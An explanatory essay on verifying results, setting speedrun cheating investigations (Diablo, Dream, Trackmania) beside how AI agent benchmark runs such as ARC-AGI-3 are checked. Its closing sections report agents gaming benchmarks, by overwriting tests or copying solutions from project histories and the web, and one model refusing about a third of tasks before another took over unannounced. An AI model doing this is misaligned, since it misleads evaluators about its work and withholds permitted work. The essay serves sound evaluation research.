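ARC Prize tested members of the public in person in San Francisco. They played for 90 minutes without instructions and had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. Staff asked them to move on after about 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

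About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. It revised or dropped the others. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game was solved by at least one person. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. In one game, only two of 14 players finished.

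The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle counts. It originally used the second-best player's count, but found that luck had too much influence. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. Switching to the median and adding the bonus together raised scores by about half a point.

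momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed and that the scoring hides superhuman play. Both points are correct. On a hard level, the "median human" may be the slower of the only two people who got through it, which is a demanding standard for an ordinary person. This doesn't make the baseline useless, but it describes a typical successful player, and the share of people who succeeded belongs next to it.

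ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a large lead, since a typical successful player would beat the median on roughly half the levels. The benchmark score doesn't reflect most of the lead, because using half as many actions gives a ratio of about 2 and the limit is 1.15.

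The result is strong evidence that Astra can work out a new game in fewer interactions than most people need. It doesn't show that Astra beats the best first-time players, or that it learns with less time or effort. The testers earned nothing extra for saving moves, and a person can often test an idea faster by pressing a button than by thinking it through. The testers also had no notepad, while Astra could carry its notes and earlier reasoning from one action to the next.

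### A novice, an expert or the record holder

Atari researchers had a dispute about human references before language models played games. They commonly reported a score in this form:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

The human scores in widely used results came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed using world records instead and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be inaccurate.

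An invented example shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. Suppose random play scores 100 points, the tester scores 1,100 and the record is 10,100. After subtracting the random score from each, an agent with 2,100 points has 200% of the tester's score but only 20% of the record. Both percentages are correct, but calling the agent "superhuman" would be misleading.

Toromanoff and colleagues also warned that the maximum playing time can greatly change Atari scores. A record may come from a session of many hours, so it is a fair reference only if the agent is allowed to play for as long.

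First-time players are the right comparison for a claim about learning. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that ARC Prize counts only a person's first run for this reason. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions that someone who already knows the game would need. The difference between that number and the best first run is the number of extra actions that exploring takes.

First-time players are a poor reference for Pokémon or Portal, because a model that has read walkthroughs is not really a novice. SpeedrunBench uses world records because they are easier to find than experienced players' typical times and leave room for improvement long after agents can finish a game. But an agent that takes four times as long as the record may still be faster than most people. Reporting an ordinary player's time alongside the record would show whether it is.

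### Cost limits and cost plots

An agent can often score higher by thinking longer or making more attempts. A spending limit is one way to control this. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) describes a $10,000 limit per run as a way to stop laboratories from overwhelming the benchmark with computing power.

Another way is to plot score against cost, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does, with a line connecting the same model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. A result is clearly better than another if it scores higher and costs less. If it scores higher but costs more, the buyer has to decide whether the extra points are worth the money.

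Such a line usually rises to the right and then flattens, because additional thinking raises the cost but improves the score less and less. But in the Standard harness, Astra's run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as its run at maximum effort and scored far lower. An agent that thinks less about each move may need many more moves, so a lower effort setting doesn't guarantee a cheaper run.

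In the Provider Adapter harness, the best run scored 1.3 points more than the cheapest and cost about $1,500 more. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so a gap this small could be luck.

ARC Prize compares these costs with the fee for its human testers, about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run averaged about $315 per game across the 55 semi-private games. If people solve 42% of their attempts at these games, as they did on the public ones, a human solution costs about $35 including the bonus. This estimate is rough because the two sets may differ in difficulty. The technical report describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder.

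ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a session would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's bill, because the retail price of a model covers much more than electricity.

Each of Astra's 12 published runs cost more than $10,000. Yet ARC Prize's testing policy limits semi-private runs to that amount, and the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less, according to its notes. The limit was still in the policy in late November 2026, even though the policy also described the two harnesses and linked to Astra's results. Neither the policy nor ARC Prize's article about Astra explains the exception.

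The limit may date from earlier benchmarks that were cheaper to run. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report already expected a full test of a frontier model to cost tens of thousands of dollars, and gave that as the reason for limiting actions. ARC Prize has also published results above its limit before. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% for $2,680 and 87.5% for $456,000 on an earlier benchmark. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), presented the first score as within the limit and the second as a separate high-compute result, but Astra's results have no such label.

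Enforcing the $10,000 limit could have cut Astra's score from 98.6% to about 57%. This estimate assumes that every game cost the same, and that ARC Prize would have stopped Astra's cheapest run, which cost $17,332, at the limit and counted the remaining games as failures. If ARC Prize stopped any other model at $10,000, that model's score isn't comparable with Astra's.

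## How speedrun communities check a run

A clock or a cost limit makes results comparable only if the run happened as the player describes. In speedrunning, moderators check a run before ranking it. Other players can challenge it later if something looks wrong, and some have done so decades after the run.

### From submission to removal

To get a run listed on speedrun.com, a player records it and submits a form with the category, time, date, game version, machine and a link to the video, as *Submitting a Speedrun* explains. If a moderator rejects the run, the player gets a reason and may fix the problem and resubmit. Common reasons are a missing video, a video that leaves out part of the run, and a breach of a game-specific rule, such as using Assist Mode in Super Mario Odyssey.

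The moderator also confirms the time. Under the *Site Rules*, the official time is the time that passes in the video between the start and end conditions. The player's own timer doesn't count because people start and stop timers by hand. One leaderboard's *Verification policy* adds that moderators may re-examine the current first-place run when a new one beats it by a small margin. This is sensible, because a small timing error in either run could reverse their order.

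Moderators can reject a run without proving that the player cheated. The *Moderation Rules* tell them to ask whether the game's community finds the evidence convincing or needs more. This standard suits a leaderboard, because cheating is hard to prove and a rejected player loses only a ranking. It also means an honest player with a poor recording can lose a record.

Moderators can remove an accepted run if somebody later finds a problem with it. The site may also ban players who submit faked runs, including those who say they only wanted to test the moderators.

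### More evidence for faster times

Moderators don't have time to study every run equally closely. Speedrun.com expects them to watch all of a category's top run, but doesn't require them to check more than small parts of a run that isn't particularly notable. Some communities also ask the fastest players to submit more than a video.

*Minecraft*, the rulebook for the game's Java Edition, does this in steps. In one of its main categories, players enter a newly generated world and try to reach the game's credits without using banned glitches. For recent versions of the game, the requirements are:

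| Time | Evidence in addition to the video |
|---|---|
| 13 minutes or slower | None unless a moderator asks |
| Under 13 minutes | The saved world, the game's logs and video of past attempts |
| Under 10 minutes | The same, plus game audio and the five previous worlds |
| Possible world record | The same, and the player must alert the moderators at once, with the game open and the recording still running |

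The logs can help show whether the player loaded a *mod*, an add-on that changes the game. A cheater could edit the logs before sending them, but the early alert leaves less time to do so. The video normally has to begin before the game generates the world, so that moderators can see that the player hasn't entered the code for a world chosen in advance.

Timing rules are also stricter for the fastest runs. Paused time doesn't normally count towards a Minecraft run, but moderators add most of it back for runs under 13 minutes. A player who pauses can think about the next move without the clock running, much like an agent whose harness freezes the game.

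### Video and the Diablo record

Moderators can use a video of the player's screen to check the route, the time and any visible glitches, but it usually can't show what other software was running. A player can also *splice* a video, joining parts of different attempts so they look like one. A skip in the music or a missing frame of animation may reveal a splice, but faulty recording software can cause the same defects, and a careful editor can avoid them.

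A record in the 1997 game Diablo shows how much a video can reveal to people who understand the game's code. The player descends through 16 dungeon levels and fights Diablo at the bottom. In January 2009 Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, submitted a run of 3 minutes 12 seconds to Speed Demos Archive. It was a *segmented* run, recorded in 27 separate parts, each of which the player may repeat until it goes well.

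Speed Demos Archive asks other players to review each run, and under its *Verification Guidelines* they should check that it appears genuine. The reviewers of Groobo's Diablo run mostly discussed the quality of the video, according to Cecil and Brown's *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*. The site published the run, and it appeared in two Guinness World Records entries.

In 2024 Allan Cecil and other enthusiasts began planning a tool-assisted run of Diablo based on Groobo's route. They noticed that the title screen in Groobo's run came from version 1.09 of the game, while the next menu showed version 1.00. A ring that Groobo had picked up also disappeared from his inventory and later reappeared.

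The decisive evidence came from the dungeon's layout. When a player starts a new game, Diablo uses the date and time, to the second, as a seed to calculate 16 numbers, one for each level, and stores them in the save file. A player can therefore retry a level many times without changing its layout. The game accepts dates from 1970 to 2038, which gives 2,177,452,800 possible dungeons.

The investigators built a program that generates the dungeon for any seed and used it to search every seed, including those that no valid date can produce. In the video, the stairs down were within seven tiles of the entrance on each of the first nine levels. No seed produced that sequence of stairs.

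They then searched for each level separately and found exact matches for 13 of the 16. These came from 12 different games, all started between 22 and 24 December 2008. The ninth level partly matched a thirteenth game, but its monsters were in positions that would occur only in a game started in 2056 or 2074. The third and fourth levels had no exact match.

This is much stronger evidence than a missing frame, because a recording fault can't change a dungeon's layout. It depends on the investigators having reproduced the level generator correctly, but the dates suggest they did. An incorrect generator would be very unlikely to match 13 levels to games from the same two days, a few weeks before Groobo submitted the run.

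Groobo replied that the run was segmented and spliced and "was never passed off as anything else". That could explain why the levels came from different games, though the retries in a segmented run are supposed to come from a single game. It doesn't explain the ninth level or the final fight, in which Diablo died after 19 fireballs. When the investigators recreated the fight with the same random numbers, the monsters behaved as in the video for only the first second and a half. The whole fight matched only when they raised each fireball's damage from 38–91 points to 78–129. That is the damage of a level 26 character, while Groobo's appeared to be level 12. He said he had used a character editor for research but not in the recorded segments.

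Speed Demos Archive removed all his Diablo runs in September 2024 and offered to restore them if he could provide something concrete in his defence. Guinness told the investigators it would consider the matter, but the records were still on its site when they finished their account. The case reached a wider audience in 2025 through reports such as PC Gamer's *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15 year world record was fake*.

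### Statistics and Dream's luck

A mod that secretly improves a player's luck may leave no trace in a video, because each lucky event looks normal and only their total number is suspicious. Moderators faced this problem in 2020 when they examined Minecraft runs by Dream, a popular YouTuber.

To finish Minecraft, a player has to open a portal with up to 12 items called eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. The fastest way to get pearls in version 1.16 was to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give a random item in return. The rods come from monsters called blazes, which sometimes drop one when they die. A player who gets lucky with the trades or the drops saves time.

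The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) counted both events over six consecutive live streams in October 2020.

| Event | Attempts | Normal rate | Expected successes | Dream's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piglin trade gives pearls | 262 | 20 in 423, or 4.73% | 12.4 | 42 (16.0%) |
| Blaze drops a rod | 305 | 50% | 152.5 | 211 (69.2%) |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least k successes in n attempts is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

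P(X ≥ k) = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts succeed. The result is about 1 in 177 billion for the pearls, with n = 262 and k = 42, and about 1 in 114 billion for the rods. Their product is about 1 in 20 sextillion, a 2 followed by 22 zeros.

These figures exaggerate the case against Dream, because people examined his streams after noticing that he was lucky. Among many players with many streams, somebody will have an unusually lucky week. The moderators therefore assumed a dishonest investigator who picks whatever looks worst, and calculated how likely they would be to find results this extreme by chance.

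| Step | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Investigator stops counting at the most suspicious moment | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Investigator picks the worst series of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | Not applied |
| Investigator picks the worst of 1,000 players | 1 in 1.2 million | Not applied |

The correction for picking streams accounts for every unbroken series an investigator could have chosen among Dream's 11 streams, from a single stream to all 11. There are 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 such series. If each has probability p of looking this lucky, the formula for at least one win in repeated games puts the chance that at least one does at no more than 1 − (1 − p)^66, or about 66p when p is very small. The correction for 1,000 players uses the same formula.

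The moderators then combined the probabilities for pearls and rods using Fisher's method, a standard way to merge independent results. If q is the product of the two probabilities, the combined value is q(1 − ln q), which was about 1 in 679 trillion. They multiplied this by 90 to get 1 in 7.5 trillion, because an investigator could pick 10 × 9 ordered pairs from ten kinds of luck.

That number is an upper limit on the chance that anyone in the community would ever have luck this suspicious in an unmodified game, not the probability that Dream was innocent. Press reports also mixed up the figures. Vice's *Huge Minecraft Streamer Dream Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* gives the odds as 1 in 177 billion, which is the uncorrected figure for pearls alone.

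The moderators' decision not to correct the rod odds for the choice of streams and player is open to question. They reasoned that people had looked at the rods only because of the pearls. If somebody had noticed both at once, leaving out those corrections would overstate the case against the player. Applying both corrections to the rods as well changes the final figure to about 1 in 160 million, which is still far too small for luck to be a plausible explanation.

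The calculation also assumes that the game's random numbers work properly. The moderators read the code and found that trades and rod drops use separate random generators, so a single fault was unlikely to favour both. Other leading players had much lower success rates, which makes a general fault in the game less likely.

Dream first objected that the data left out five other streams and thousands of attempts he had made offline, according to Dot Esports. The objection is weak because bad luck on other days doesn't make good luck on these days more likely, and the correction already covered all 11 streams. He then hired an anonymous astrophysicist, who wrote a 19-page reply. Smith reports in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team* that the moderators rejected the reply and said there was "no feasible, legitimate way" to get his results.

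According to Defector's *Let's Dive Into This Minecraft YouTuber Speedrunning Drama*, Dream gave the moderators some files that showed which programs had been running, but they pointed out that he could have changed the files in the ten days before the investigation began. He told them he had deleted the folder containing his mods.

In a statement on 30 May 2021, quoted by Kotaku Australia, Dream admitted that he had used "a disallowed modification" in about six streams. He said that this was an accident, that a developer he had hired to make mods for his videos had added changes to a recording mod, and that he hadn't known they were active in his speedruns.

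The admission confirmed the main finding that something had changed the odds. The statistics couldn't show whether Dream knew about the mod, because it would have the same effect whether he knew or not. The moderators went beyond this evidence when they concluded that somebody modified the game "in order to manipulate" the rates.

Intent can also affect the penalty. According to the moderators' 2020 announcement, *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results*, they still accepted runs from former cheaters at the time but demanded exhaustive proof. The later Minecraft rulebook is harsher. If a player cheats deliberately, moderators reject all of that player's past and future runs, although the player may appeal the ban on future ones.

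### Input files and the Trackmania investigation

An input file, like those recorded by early Doom players and tool-assisted speedrunners, gives a checker more evidence than a video. If the same inputs always produce the same result in the game, anyone can replay the file in their own copy and see whether it produces the claimed time. Splicing a video or installing a mod on the player's computer doesn't help a cheater, because the inputs have to finish the game on the checker's copy.

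Playback works only if the checker starts from the same conditions as the original run. *Submission #9396*, a tool-assisted run of Diablo by staphen, AJenbo and colleagues, therefore lists the exact versions of the emulator, Windows and the game.

A successful playback proves that the inputs work, but not that a person entered them live. Someone could build the file frame by frame and present it as a real-time run. The forum post *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable* explains that replays in two of the Trackmania racing games contain only inputs and always play back the same way. Some players similarly cheated by using outside software to slow the game down while they drove, which gave them more time to react. Their replays ran at normal speed and looked ordinary.

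The inputs recorded in the replays showed that the drivers had slowed the game down. If a driver can tap a key eight times a second and runs the game at half speed, the replay can show 16 taps per second of game time.

In 2021 the player donadigo, who had made a tool that displays a replay's inputs, used it on a run by Riolu, one of Trackmania's best-known drivers. The steering was so jittery that the tool seemed broken, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games*. When the tool turned out to be working, donadigo and the YouTuber Wirtual compared the runs Riolu had driven live on stream with his offline recordings. The offline runs had far more of these rapid inputs.

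They also measured how fast top players can tap on a keyboard, a controller and a steering wheel, and wrote a script to search public replays for much faster tapping, according to GGRecon's *Did The Biggest TrackMania Streamer Get Caught Cheating?* They accused seven top players, and the suspicious runs went back more than a decade.

Comparing Riolu's own runs gives better evidence than a general limit on tapping speed, because an unusual technique or controller would probably show up in his live runs too. The search for rapid inputs can still miss a driver who slowed the game but steered smoothly.

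The developer, Nadeo, reviewed 15 years of records itself. In July 2021 it announced that it would remove the cheated ones, most of which belonged to ten accounts. In GGRecon's *Nordavind’s Bergie*, the player coordinator of Riolu's esports team said the team dropped him after getting Nadeo's feedback on the evidence.

### The Dragster time

In 1982 Todd Rogers reported a time of 5.51 seconds in Dragster, a short racing game for the Atari 2600. He sent a Polaroid photograph as evidence to the game's publisher, Activision, according to HotHardware's *Gamer Loses Decades Old Atari Dragster Guinness World Record Over Cheating Allegations*. Activision confirmed the time in its newsletter. Twin Galaxies, an organisation that tracks game records, relied on Activision's word, and the record stood for 35 years.

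Two players, MrWint and Omnigamer, later took the game's program apart to find out how to match the time. They found that 5.51 seconds was impossible, according to TASVideos (2018). A member of Twin Galaxies formally disputed the record in 2017, and in early 2018 the organisation removed all of Rogers's scores and banned him. The analysis it accepted showed that the fastest possible time in normal play was 5.57 seconds, which several players had reached.

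According to Boing Boing (2018), Rogers argued that Activision's certification was enough. Twin Galaxies replied in its decision, quoted by Stevivor, that it could find neither the original evidence nor anyone willing to say on the record that they had seen it. The software analysis is good evidence that a normal console can't produce the time, but it doesn't show how the time got into the photograph. Without the original evidence, that may be impossible to find out.

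### Who does the checking

In *Regarding the Board Verifiers*, the checkers for one leaderboard remind players that they are unpaid volunteers and may miss a banned glitch or get a time wrong. Speedrun.com generally gives moderators 21 days to process a run, but the moderators of Minecraft Classic, an early version of the game, once apologised for runs that had waited 47 days. Checking one Diablo run took Cecil's group months and several specialists, and a few volunteers couldn't do that for every submission.

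Moderators also often compete on the leaderboards they run. Speedrun.com forbids them to favour anyone but generally lets them approve their own runs. Some leaderboards forbid this, and the site itself forbids it for verifiers, its most junior checkers. Extending that ban to everyone would be an easy improvement for any game with at least two active moderators.

The Dragster case involved a different conflict, because Rogers worked for Twin Galaxies from 1999 to 2012, according to TechSpot's *Todd Rogers disgraced as world record Dragster score is discredited*. That doesn't prove that anyone protected his record, but it is a good reason for outsiders to review disputes about people connected to the organisation.

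A good reputation can also protect a false record. Destructoid argues that the Diablo run lasted 15 years because the runner was well known in a small community and nobody wanted to check it. Some players came to doubt his luck after years without seeing anything like it, but doubt alone wasn't enough to challenge the record. Meanwhile, fewer people attempted speedruns of the game because the time seemed out of reach. After the investigation, players returned to it, and one finished in about five minutes in a single sitting, using a dungeon chosen in advance.

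The moderators who investigated Dream published their findings about two months after the streams, while the Diablo record stood for 15 years. This is partly because far more people were watching Dream, and partly because his runs were easier to check. Counting pearls takes patience and basic statistics, but searching Diablo's dungeons required a reconstruction of the game's code. The reviewers of 2009 didn't have one, so they could easily have missed the problem even if they had been suspicious. The later investigation was possible because Speed Demos Archive had kept the video.

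## How agent runs are checked

Speedrun moderators mainly check whether the player really performed the run and followed the rules. Someone checking an agent's run also needs to know which model chose the moves, what help the harness gave it, how many attempts the developers made, and whether the model's training included the game. Checking all of this takes more than one record.

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
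|---|---|---|
| Live stream | Spliced video, failed attempts that nobody mentions | Hints in the prompt, hidden tools |
| Full action log | Wrong action counts, web searches for the answer | Anything the harness didn't record |
| Replay of the inputs | A false time or score, impossible moves | Who chose the inputs |
| Public server record | An altered game, reloading after a death | Outside help, attempts under other names |
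| Open harness code | Planted answers, hints about particular games | A different version of the code in the actual run |
| Rerun by a third party | Invented scores, lucky runs, a person helping | Faults in the benchmark, which affect both runs |
| Private tasks | Memorised solutions, a harness fitted to known games | Training on very similar tasks |

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a public server, which is good evidence that nobody changed the game or reloaded a save. But the server receives only keystrokes, which don't show whether a model or a person sent them. Its records don't give a reliable count of attempts either, because anyone can open a new account, as the makers of SWAGGINZZZ did after failed attempts.

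### How ARC Prize tests a model

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* combines most of these methods. For well-known models, ARC Prize runs the test itself. It publishes its testing code, replays of the models' games, and a configuration file for each model with the effort level and token limits. Models get no tools, such as web search or code execution, unless that file lists them.

The replays don't include the runs behind the official score, because those would reveal the semi-private games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for example, the linked replays are of public games, while the scores next to them come from semi-private ones.

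Each score comes from a single run, sometimes at only one effort level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 played ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. Astra's scores in the Standard harness varied widely with effort, so Opus 5 might have scored quite differently at another effort level.

Public code makes changes to a test easier to notice. In a June 2026 thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explained that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, which left them no notes for the next turn. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to tell models more clearly that their notes would carry forward, and linked to the exact change. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Comparisons between those models and Opus 4.8 therefore partly reflect the new prompt.

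Independent developers can post results on a separate community leaderboard, and ARC Prize selects a few exceptional ones to verify. The developer has to publish the full solution and supply a notebook that runs with one click and finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize reviews the code to check that it follows the rules and doesn't save the private tasks or send them to unknown services. It then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the notebook with its own accounts. The developer has never seen these games, so hidden answers to the public games won't help even if the code review misses them.

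ARC Prize investigates if it suspects that someone has targeted the private tasks or manipulated a result. It can remove the result, announce that it was invalid and exclude those responsible from future tests, permanently if necessary. Under the Minecraft rulebook, all of a deliberate cheater's past runs are rejected, not just the affected ones.

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies and announced five leading laboratories as sponsors in November 2025. Under its policy, donors get no access to private tasks and no influence over results, and staff with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about that company's models. An academic panel reviews the general method but not each result. Outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize on the semi-private scores because they don't have the games and can't rerun them.

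### Private games and the gap between scores

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the provider's servers, so it requires the provider not to keep the data. It reserves the fully private games for its competition and shares them with very few partners.

The rule against keeping data can stop a model from being tested. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention for that model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic has since let some organisations use Fable without data retention. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5's scores on the two older ARC benchmarks but none on ARC-AGI-3, where the later Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%.

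Private games are useful because developers can unintentionally fit a harness to the games they know. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

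The example shows that the harness helped in some new games and not in others, which its developers could learn only by testing it on games they hadn't used in development. ARC Prize draws the stronger conclusion that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but TR87 wasn't one of the three development games either. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), a prize-winning competitor similarly reports that results on the public games didn't predict scores on the hidden leaderboard well.

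Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two older benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning matched numbers to the colours that ARC tasks use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC tasks, but not that it included the private ones. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones.

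When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it compares the public and semi-private scores. It allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Its policy describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder, so ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher. However, two models with published scores on both sets scored higher on the public games.

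| Model | Public games | Semi-private games | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% | 5.5 |

ARC Prize said the Opus 4.8 difference arose because it had designed the public games to be easier, which agrees with the technical report. Two low scores are weak evidence alone, but together with those two statements they suggest that the policy is wrong about the direction of the difference. Newer models don't help answer this, because one that scores 99.9% on the semi-private games can hardly score higher on the public ones.

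Under ARC Prize's policy, a shrinking gap between the public and semi-private scores may mean that semi-private tasks have leaked. This check works if the semi-private score starts out lower, because a leak would raise it towards the public score. If it starts out higher, as ARC Prize expects on ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap.

The 15-point limit applies in either direction, but it is loose. A submission that scores 15% or less on the public games stays within the limit even if it scores zero on the semi-private ones. The limit would also miss overfitting as small as the 5.62 points that Lehmann and Vahdati found.

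ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has no such check on its ARC-AGI-3 results. Developers report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize normally doesn't verify them. To show how little a public score can prove, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human solutions and, according to the technical report, scores 100% on the public games. The leaderboard lists what is apparently the same program, the "Human Intelligence Harness", at 95.3%, higher than ten of the other 13 ARC-AGI-3 entries.

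### Why a replay proves less for an agent

In a deterministic game, anyone can replay an agent's actions as they would a speedrun. The ARC-AGI-3 engine can re-execute recorded games, and ARC Prize tests this with known wins and losses. With the game and the action log, a checker can recount the moves and recalculate the score.

Replaying the actions doesn't rerun the model, which may play differently the second time. The checker can compare the overall scores, but those also vary, with a standard deviation of about 4 points in Lehmann and Vahdati's repeats of one harness. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of:

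4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points

Two legitimate runs would then differ by more than 11 points about one time in 20, so a rerun that scores eight points lower is little evidence that the original result was false.

The model may also become unavailable. On 12 June, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). A researcher who had tested Fable 5 through AWS could not repeat the run there while access was closed. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep their own copies.

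A replay doesn't show who chose the inputs either, so moves from the Human Intelligence Harness would look like skilled play by a model. In SpeedrunBench's offline Pokémon test, a model could submit mostly Opus 5's inputs with a few changes. Fujinuma and colleagues disclosed this, but a developer could pass on a recording the same way without saying so.

The Trackmania investigators could recognise slowed-down driving because there is a limit to how fast people can tap a key. An agent's inputs have no comparable physical limit, so a checker needs evidence from outside the game, such as the provider's record of the model's calls. That record isn't conclusive either, because a cheater could call the model and ignore its answers.

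Sometimes a second model takes over without the tester asking for it. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it partway through, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A separate log entry recorded the change, but the response didn't mention it. The evaluators therefore reported results both for tasks that Fable 5 did alone and for those that included Opus 4.8's work. Without the log, they might have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

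### Checking the benchmark itself

Even an honest run can get a misleading score if the benchmark is faulty. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes task validity (whether the task tests the intended skill) from outcome validity (whether the score correctly records success).

In the corridor game, a door that opened by itself after a minute would break task validity, because a player who did nothing could get through. Counting a game as finished whenever it closed without an error would break outcome validity.

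Zhu and colleagues developed the checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, then applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with how they reported results.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
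| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Up to 28 points too low |

The OSWorld figure of 28% is the largest possible loss. The changes broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, so only an agent that could have solved all 13 would lose that much. Still, the example shows that faults can also make an agent look less capable than it is.

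In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the checklist, Kang gives an example of the KernelBench fault. Sakana AI used an AI system to write fast programs for graphics chips, and 31% of the programs the benchmark marked correct were wrong. Kang adds that fixing the errors in SWE-bench Verified would change about 24% of its leaderboard rankings.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its scorer counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even when the command had never run. Zhu and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in another task after practice runs passed it suspiciously often. Together, the fixes reduced overestimation by 33 points.

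In 2025 many of the known benchmark faults let agents pass by accident, but agents now often look for shortcuts. Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used for its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) let agents find solutions on the web or in project histories left in the test files. It removed the histories from its copies and sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. BenchJack has since automated the search for such faults.

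Some newer benchmarks run similar checks during development. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize has a program make up to a million random moves, and the program must not beat any level after the first. ARC Prize also aims for a random player to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. A random player beats the first level of the game LS20 more often, once in 355 tries, but ARC Prize accepts some lucky wins on first levels.

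### Reading the logs

A correct score can still come from undeclared help or an exploit, so reviewers also read the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends recording the agent's instructions, actions and final answer, as well as what the scorer received and how it reached its decision. The model's reasoning is especially useful because a plan to cheat may appear there before the agent acts on it.

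*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises reviewers to start with a specific question. In its example, reviewers examined runs of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, to find out whether the test had worked as intended. Answering that question requires different evidence from finding out whether the agent can solve the tasks.

ARC Prize used both people and AI to review 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. People first wrote a correct strategy for each game. Coding agents then compared the models' reasoning with that strategy and looked for patterns across games, and a person checked the findings. In KA59, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions even though it had misunderstood what clicking did. It kept the same mistaken idea in the second level and got stuck. The first-level score, though correct, was poor evidence that the model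 understood the game.

For its Laguna models, Poolside used an AI judge to look for known kinds of cheating, followed by manual review, and found no significant cheating. Poolside was checking its own models, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

Other reviewers have found cheating at very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts, or 3.4%. Another audit found that Claude Opus models had taken the solution from the project's history in 18–25% of their passes on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor put the figure at 63% for Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, perhaps partly because it also counted solutions taken from the web.

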